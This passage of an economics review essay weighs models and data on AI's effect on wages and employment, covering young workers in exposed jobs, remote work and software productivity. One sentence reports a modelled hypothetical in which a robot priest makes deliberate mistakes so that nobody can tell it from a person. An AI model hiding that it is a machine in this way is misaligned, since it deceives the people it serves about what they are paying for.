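The result assumes that markets are competitive, that doubling all inputs doubles output, and that new technology or investment caused the share to fall. If companies used their market power to take a larger share, Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall instead.

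Another weakness is that the estimate depends on the unit of capital. In the simplest case of their formula, output per hour is A × k^(1 − labour share), where k is capital per hour of work and A is a fixed level of productivity. Suppose k is $250 and the labour share falls from 60 to 59 percent. The formula then gives a wage increase of about 4 percent. If we write the same capital as 0.25 thousand dollars and keep A fixed, it gives a decrease of about 3 percent. The extra term in their full formula doesn't remove the problem. The 16 percent figure is therefore weak evidence.

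The possibility they describe is still real, and it appears in the table based on Korinek and Suh's model. As automation rises to 70 percent, the labour share falls from 100 to 65 percent while the average wage more than quadruples. After that, both fall. Even a reliable estimate for 1954 to 2019 would describe only those years, so it could not rule out a later peak.

### Work that people want people to do

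Some jobs may stay with humans because customers prefer it. People still watch human chess champions even though programs play better. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. If there are enough of these jobs, wages in their model can keep growing even after machines can do every job.

Suppose people always spent 20 percent of their income on services they would accept only from a person. Labour's share of income could never fall below 20 percent. If it fell from 60 percent to that level, the average wage would return to its original level once output per worker had tripled, and it would rise after that. A modest but firm preference for human work could therefore support good wages in a very rich economy.

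How firmly people prefer a human worker depends on why they prefer one. Someone who prefers a human therapist because she understands people better may switch once an AI system understands them as well. Restrepo thinks enough computing could make up for a missing "human touch", and asks whether parents would refuse a far better AI doctor for a sick child because it lacked that touch. His example is persuasive for medicine, where patients mainly want to recover, but less so for a football match or a funeral, where human involvement is much of what people pay for.

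Korinek and Suh see two ways even nostalgic jobs could disappear. If AI judges proved much fairer than human ones, people might find it hard to defend leaving cases to human error. And a robot priest might make deliberate mistakes so that nobody could tell it from a person. Customers who care about the difference would then need reliable proof that they were paying for human work.

The number of such jobs also matters. Strong demand for human singers may support only a few of them, because a famous singer can reach millions through recordings. Nursing and teaching small children employ far more people, since one person can look after only a limited number of others. But customers might accept a machine in these jobs if it were good enough.

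Governments could also reserve jobs for people by law. In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, a planner who wants the fastest possible wage growth lets automation run for 14 years and then slows it down, so wages keep growing instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually it gives up almost all the output it could have had.

### What the models disagree about

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) finds that AI raises wages unless it substitutes for workers far more easily than standard estimates suggest. But those estimates come mostly from earlier machines, and the other models' results depend heavily on assumptions that such data can't settle.

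| Assumption | How the models differ | What could be measured |
|---|---|---|
| Whether machines can eventually do every task | Restrepo assumes they can. Korinek and Suh and Jones and Tonetti consider both cases. | Whether AI's success rate keeps rising on the hardest and longest tasks in each occupation |
| How easily one task makes up for another | Jones and Tonetti assume it is very hard. Autor and Kausik estimate that capital replaces labour fairly easily. | Whether the share of income spent on computing rises or falls as computing gets cheaper |
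| How fast automation moves compared with investment | Korinek and Suh get rising or collapsing wages depending on the speed. | The share of tasks that machines take over each year, and the growth of capital per worker |
| What it costs to replace a worker | Restrepo makes this cost decide wages. Korinek and Suh assume one unit of capital replaces one worker in any task that machines can do. | The full cost of a finished piece of work by AI, including supervision and corrections, compared with a person's pay |
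| Whether other resources stay scarce | Restrepo expects AI to expand their supply. In Korinek and Suh's extended model, fixed resources pull wages down. | Rents and energy prices compared with wages, especially near data centres |
| How much people value human work for its own sake | Restrepo treats it as an extra cost that computing can cover. Korinek and Suh allow some jobs to stay human for good. | How much more customers pay for a person when they know the quality is the same |

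None of these measurements directly tests whether reinstatement is failing. Researchers could test this by recording when new kinds of jobs appear and how long it is before AI does most of the work in them at a lower cost than people. If that interval stayed at decades, people would have time to learn each new job and earn a living from it, but if it shrank to a year or two, many jobs would be gone before anyone had finished training.

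## Do the effects on work so far differ from those of earlier technologies?

Economists can now check some of these ideas against data from the nearly four years since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Surveys, payroll records and software projects provide some evidence of how AI has affected work, most of it from the United States.

### How fast AI has spread

Comparing the speed of AI with that of earlier technologies requires a starting point for each. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) starts from the first product that people could use: the first mass-market personal computers in 1977, the commercial internet when it opened in 1995, and GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in 2019. It also dates the products that became mass standards, the IBM PC in 1981 and ChatGPT in 2022.

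| Technology and date | American workers using it for their jobs | Years since first usable product | Years since mass standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, 1984 | 25% | 7 | 3 |
| Computers, 1993 | 46% | 16 | 12 |
| Internet, 2001 | 42% | 6 | – |
| Generative AI, mid-2024 | 33% | 5 | under 2 |
| Generative AI, spring 2026 | 45% | 7 | about 3½ |

AI has spread among workers about as fast as the internet and more than twice as fast as computers, if each is counted from its first usable product. If they are counted from the product that became the mass standard, AI took less than four years to reach a share of workers that computers took twelve years to reach. The second count seems fairer, because the first starts with GPT-2, and few office workers could have done anything useful with it. But AI was also easier to adopt, since employers had to buy a computer for each desk, while anyone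 who already has a computer can open ChatGPT in a browser. Electricity spread more slowly than any of these. Eight years after the Niagara power line of 1896, electric motors supplied only a tenth of factory power.

Firms have adopted AI more slowly than their workers have. The US Census Bureau found that 3.7 percent of firms with employees used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, and 10 percent did in October 2025. A month later it began asking about AI in any business function. By that broader measure, the share rose from about 18 percent in late 2025 to 22 percent in July 2026 and 24 percent in October 2026. The jump from 10 to 18 percent came mostly from the new question rather than from a sudden rise in adoption.

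Other surveys give much higher figures. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and about 70 percent said their firms used AI. Allen (2026) compares three surveys in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* and points out that they question different people. Firm size matters too. If nine firms with five workers each don't use AI and one firm with 500 does, only 10 percent of the firms use it, but that one firm employs 92 percent of the workers.

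*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports that AI saved about 2.2 percent of all working hours in early 2026, up from 1.6 percent a year earlier. In a 40-hour week, that is 52 minutes for the average worker, or roughly two hours for each worker who uses AI. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) calls adoption widespread but shallow. In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3 percent of tasks are done with AI by at least half of the people who do them.

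People may also misjudge the time they save. The Market Monetarist's *No, AI Will Not Take Your Job Within the next Two Years* (2026), a post by a sceptical economist, cites a 2025 METR trial in which 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had made them 20 percent faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

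### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most discussed evidence of an effect on jobs comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to language models and compared the two most exposed with the other three.

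Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the more exposed jobs fell by about 11 percent after November 2022, while employment in the less exposed jobs grew by about 10 percent. Employment in the exposed jobs therefore ended about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). Only about half of that gap comes from an actual fall in employment, and the rest comes from growth in the less exposed jobs.

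The shortfall was 15 percent a year earlier. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks, and employment was flat or rising where they mainly use it to support their own work. Older workers in exposed jobs showed no comparable gap. Employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent overall, and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

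Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that AI more easily replaces knowledge from textbooks than knowledge from practice, which would explain why it affects young workers first. Furman, for example, thinks AI, with guidance from senior colleagues, could have done 95 percent of his work as a junior White House economist in the 1990s, but much less of his later job, which consisted largely of meetings, speeches and testimony.

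The researchers call their findings descriptive and don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for the education that occupations require, and more and less exposed jobs had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Large firms make up a greater share of the sample than of the economy, and about 30 percent of the sample's records had no job title, though the researchers filled in some titles from the same worker's other records.

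### Is remote work to blame?

Many of the jobs that AI can do can also be done from home. If firms avoid hiring beginners into remote jobs, where it is harder to learn from colleagues, the resulting drop in hiring could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, tested this with 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they looked at AI exposure alone, moving from a low-exposure to a high-exposure occupation (a difference of two standard deviations) was associated with a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires. They found the same result when they looked at remote work alone. When they estimated both together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from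 zero.

Suppose junior hiring falls by five points in every job that people can do from home, and nowhere else. If most of those jobs are also exposed to AI, a study that looks only at AI exposure will find a fall of nearly five points. To separate the two causes, researchers have to rely on jobs that have one feature without the other. There are few of these, so small differences in how researchers classify jobs can change the answer.

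The timing also fits remote work better than AI as an explanation. The Harvard economist David Deming told OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT's release. According to Michigan Public's *Remote work -- not AI -- has sidelined recent college graduates, research finds* (2026), researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that unemployment rose by a fifth among graduates under 29 after the pandemic but fell slightly among older graduates. They attribute the difference to remote work. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. This suggests that a generally weaker market for young workers explains part of the trend.

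But Brynjolfsson and colleagues also accounted for remote work and still found a gap. Their study counts everyone on the payroll, while Lambert and Schindler's looks at who gets hired. The ADP gap also kept widening in the first half of 2026, after Lambert and Schindler's data ends. Something that happened in 2021 or 2022 is a poor explanation for a gap that is still growing, unless its effects take years to build up. The recent widening is therefore probably the best evidence that AI plays a part.

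Deming suggests in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* (Forked Lightning) that the two causes, remote work and AI, may work together. When offices went remote, firms had to break junior jobs into separate tasks that people could do and hand over online. Those tasks are also easier to give to a machine. If he is right, the question of how much each cause contributed to the decline may have no clear answer, because remote work made AI's effect possible.

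### How the findings fit together

In a revised version of Yotzov and colleagues' survey, nine in ten executives said AI had changed neither employment nor productivity at their firms over the previous three years. The average reported effect was zero for employment and 0.29 percent for productivity, according to The Market Monetarist. In Denmark, a study that Esposito and Zhang cite found no effect on earnings or hours two years after workers adopted AI, and it ruled out changes of more than 2 percent.

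A 19 percent gap among young workers is compatible with all of this. If workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs make up 4 percent of the workforce, a firm with 200 employees would have eight of them, and a 19 percent shortfall would be between one and two jobs over more than three years. The firm may have left a vacancy open or hired someone older. Its chief executive could truthfully say that AI had not changed employment, even if eight applicants in a town with several such firms found none of them hiring.

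There is also no clear gap in data on whole industries. Esposito and Zhang compared 72 American industries between the end of 2022 and early 2026. Establishments that were already open lost jobs equal to 14.7 percent of 2019 employment in industries with high exposure to language models and 12.5 percent in industries with low exposure. The 2.2-point difference has a standard error of 1.9 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Overall, new establishments added more jobs than existing ones lost.

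Esposito and Zhang's simulations help explain why payroll data may show so little. In their model, AI makes computing 50 percent more efficient and lowers the effort of starting a new product. If the whole gain arrived at once, paid hours would fall by 4.6 percent immediately. If it spread over about seven years, they would fall by at most 0.23 percent and then recover. That fall would be too small to see in payroll statistics, and Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that the data would look the same if AI had no effect on employment.

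Studies can also disagree because some leave out new firms. Between 1978 and 1998, American firms that had existed before 1978 lost 5.7 million jobs, while firms that opened in 1978 or later added 43 million. A researcher who followed only the older firms would have seen jobs disappear as computers spread. The ADP study's main sample is also a fixed set of firms, though the gap it reports for young workers remains when firms that enter or leave are included. Two recent studies that Esposito and Zhang cite find that 10 to 20 percent more firms are forming in industries where AI is most useful to founders. But these figures count applications and registrations, and many new firms never hire anyone. Esposito and Zhang both work at micro1, a company, and Esposito also works at Northeastern University.

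### More work, but not many more results

People use AI most intensively in programming, so programming provides the earliest evidence of what happens when AI does a large share of the work. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the engineers' output, measured in pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change that a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the program. Their data covered 802 developers and almost 200,000 pull requests.

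The company nearly reached its target in the tenth month. Developers' output rose by only about 12 percent when they started using AI, then kept growing as they gained experience. The increase was large in newer projects and barely visible in old ones. At most a fifth of the increase came from working more days. Code changes also became larger, so developers were not just splitting the same work into smaller pieces. But each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests. Automated review soon covered more of them than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

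The share of software changes that the company later had to undo did not rise, though some faults take years to appear. Developers chose when to start using AI, so the size of its effect is uncertain. The company also paid for unlimited use and encouraged experiments, so He and colleagues regard its gains as an upper bound for what other firms can expect.

Their study doesn't show whether customers got more or better software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) comes closer. It followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers share and manage code, and matched each one with a similar developer from a year earlier. The gain from using all current types of AI tool shrinks at almost every stage between writing code and releasing a product.

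| What they measured | Output with AI, compared with output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

They attribute the pattern to weak links. Each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, so extra code does little to make up for a shortage of people to check and release it. If code and human effort have equal weight at a stage, even unlimited code would raise that stage's output by only about 26 percent at this elasticity.

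The gain may not reach users at all. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps has grown since mid-2025 in three of four large app stores and changed little in the fourth, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not grown in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The study also leaves out software that companies build for themselves, so it could miss some of the benefit.

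The difference between time saved and measured productivity follows the same pattern. If workers had used all the time they saved to produce more, output per hour would have risen by about 2 percent. The executives reported a rise of 0.29 percent, about a seventh as much. Some workers may have spent the saved time on breaks or unnecessary work. The two surveys cover different countries and dates, so the ratio is approximate.

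Computers also took time to raise productivity. In 1987, ten years after the first mass-market personal computers, the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Research cited by He and colleagues found that the computing investments of the 1970s to 1990s raised productivity only when combined with new skills, reorganised work and decentralised decisions. AI's weak effect on final output is therefore normal for this stage of a new technology. But a technology that never had a large effect would look the same at this stage, so we can't use the comparison with computers to predict how large AI's eventual effect will be.

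### What economists expect

In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed a four-sentence letter, "We Must Act Now". The signatories included 16 Nobel laureates and some executives at AI companies, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). They write that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time. They name large-scale job displacement as a risk and major gains in living standards as an opportunity.

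Stanford's Digital Economy Lab organised the letter and also published the ADP study, which found no widespread displacement. The two are consistent because the letter is about what could happen over a decade, and it uses the words "may" and "could". It shows that many leading economists take the possibility of a break with the past seriously, but it doesn't show that they have seen one.

Futurism reports that 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) took part in a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities. On average, the economists gave a 47 percent chance to moderate progress by 2030, in which AI can complete complex projects under supervision. They gave a 14 percent chance to rapid progress, in which AI can do years of research in days and act as independently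 as a chief executive. The remaining 39 percent was for slower progress.

If AI progress is rapid, the economists expect 59.3 percent of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2030, compared with 61.9 percent now. About one in 24 people in today's labour force would have left it. That would be serious, but much milder than the collapse of wages in some economic models. The forecast suggests that even when economists assume extremely capable AI, they expect firms to take more than four years to use it fully.

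Some heads of AI companies expect much larger effects. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports Dario Amodei's warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years. In early 2026, Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, predicted that most office work would be fully automated within 12 to 18 months. His deadline falls in 2027, and he will almost certainly be wrong, because only a quarter of American firms use AI at all.

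Sceptics point to similar earlier forecasts. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better within five or ten years. American regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, yet hospitals are short of radiologists, partly because an ageing population needs more scans. Hinton was largely right that AI would spread through the field, but he overlooked that radiologists also check a patient's history, judge what is urgent and explain results to other doctors.

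The Market Monetarist makes two arguments against rapid job losses. The much better one is that firms take years to change how they work. The author recalls that online shopping became important only 15 to 20 years after companies first rushed to build websites. He also argues that language models can't think abstractly and have not fundamentally improved since 2022, but their recent solutions to open problems in mathematics have made that claim hard to defend. The first argument doesn't depend on the second, since even a very capable system can't help a hospital that isn't allowed to give it patient records.

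Executives expect modest changes. Those surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years, while employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5 percent. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate survey of nearly 750 executives, in which large companies expected to reduce staff because of AI and small ones expected slight growth. Executives know their own plans, but they may be no better than anyone else at predicting what AI will be able to do in three years.

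### What would mark a break with the past

Earlier technologies reduced employment in particular occupations, such as weaving and telephone operation, and some took a long time to raise productivity. AI would break with this pattern only if it affected the economy as a whole in a way that earlier technologies did not.

| What would be new | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Most firms reorganise their work around AI within a few years, instead of decades | Not seen. About 24 percent of American firms use AI in any function. |
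| Demand falls for experienced workers in many unrelated occupations at once | Mixed. The ADP data shows no comparable gap for them, but another tracker shows a smaller gap for all ages. |
| Output per worker rises quickly while typical pay falls | Not seen. Executives report little effect on productivity, and the ADP data shows little change in base pay. |
| People who lose or can't get exposed jobs fail to find other work, and total employment falls | Not seen. Young graduates' unemployment has risen, but total employment has held up. |
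| AI takes over new kinds of jobs soon after they appear | Unknown, because nobody has measured it directly. |

The tracker in the second row comes from Revelio Labs, which uses workers' professional profiles instead of payrolls. Esposito and Zhang report that by August 2026 it showed a gap of 20 percent for the youngest workers in the most exposed occupations and 7 percent for workers of all ages. Profiles are less reliable than payroll records because people may update them late or not at all. But if payroll data began to show a similar gap among workers in their forties, it would be much harder to attribute the gap to remote work or a shortage of training. Revelio also found that the number of people in AI-related jobs had grown by 19 percent since November 2022, compared with 3 percent in other jobs, so at least some new work still goes to people.

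The fourth sign matters most to workers and is the most likely to mislead. A lost job usually appears in the statistics sooner than a new kind of job, because officials have to recognise the new work before they can classify it, and founders often work for themselves before they hire anyone. Suppose AI removes 100,000 jobs a year and creates another 100,000, but the new ones enter the statistics three years late. After three years the figures will show a loss of 300,000 jobs, and the recorded loss will stay at that level while the pattern lasts, even though the actual number of jobs has never changed. A loss that kept growing after the delay had passed would be much stronger evidence of a break from earlier technologies.
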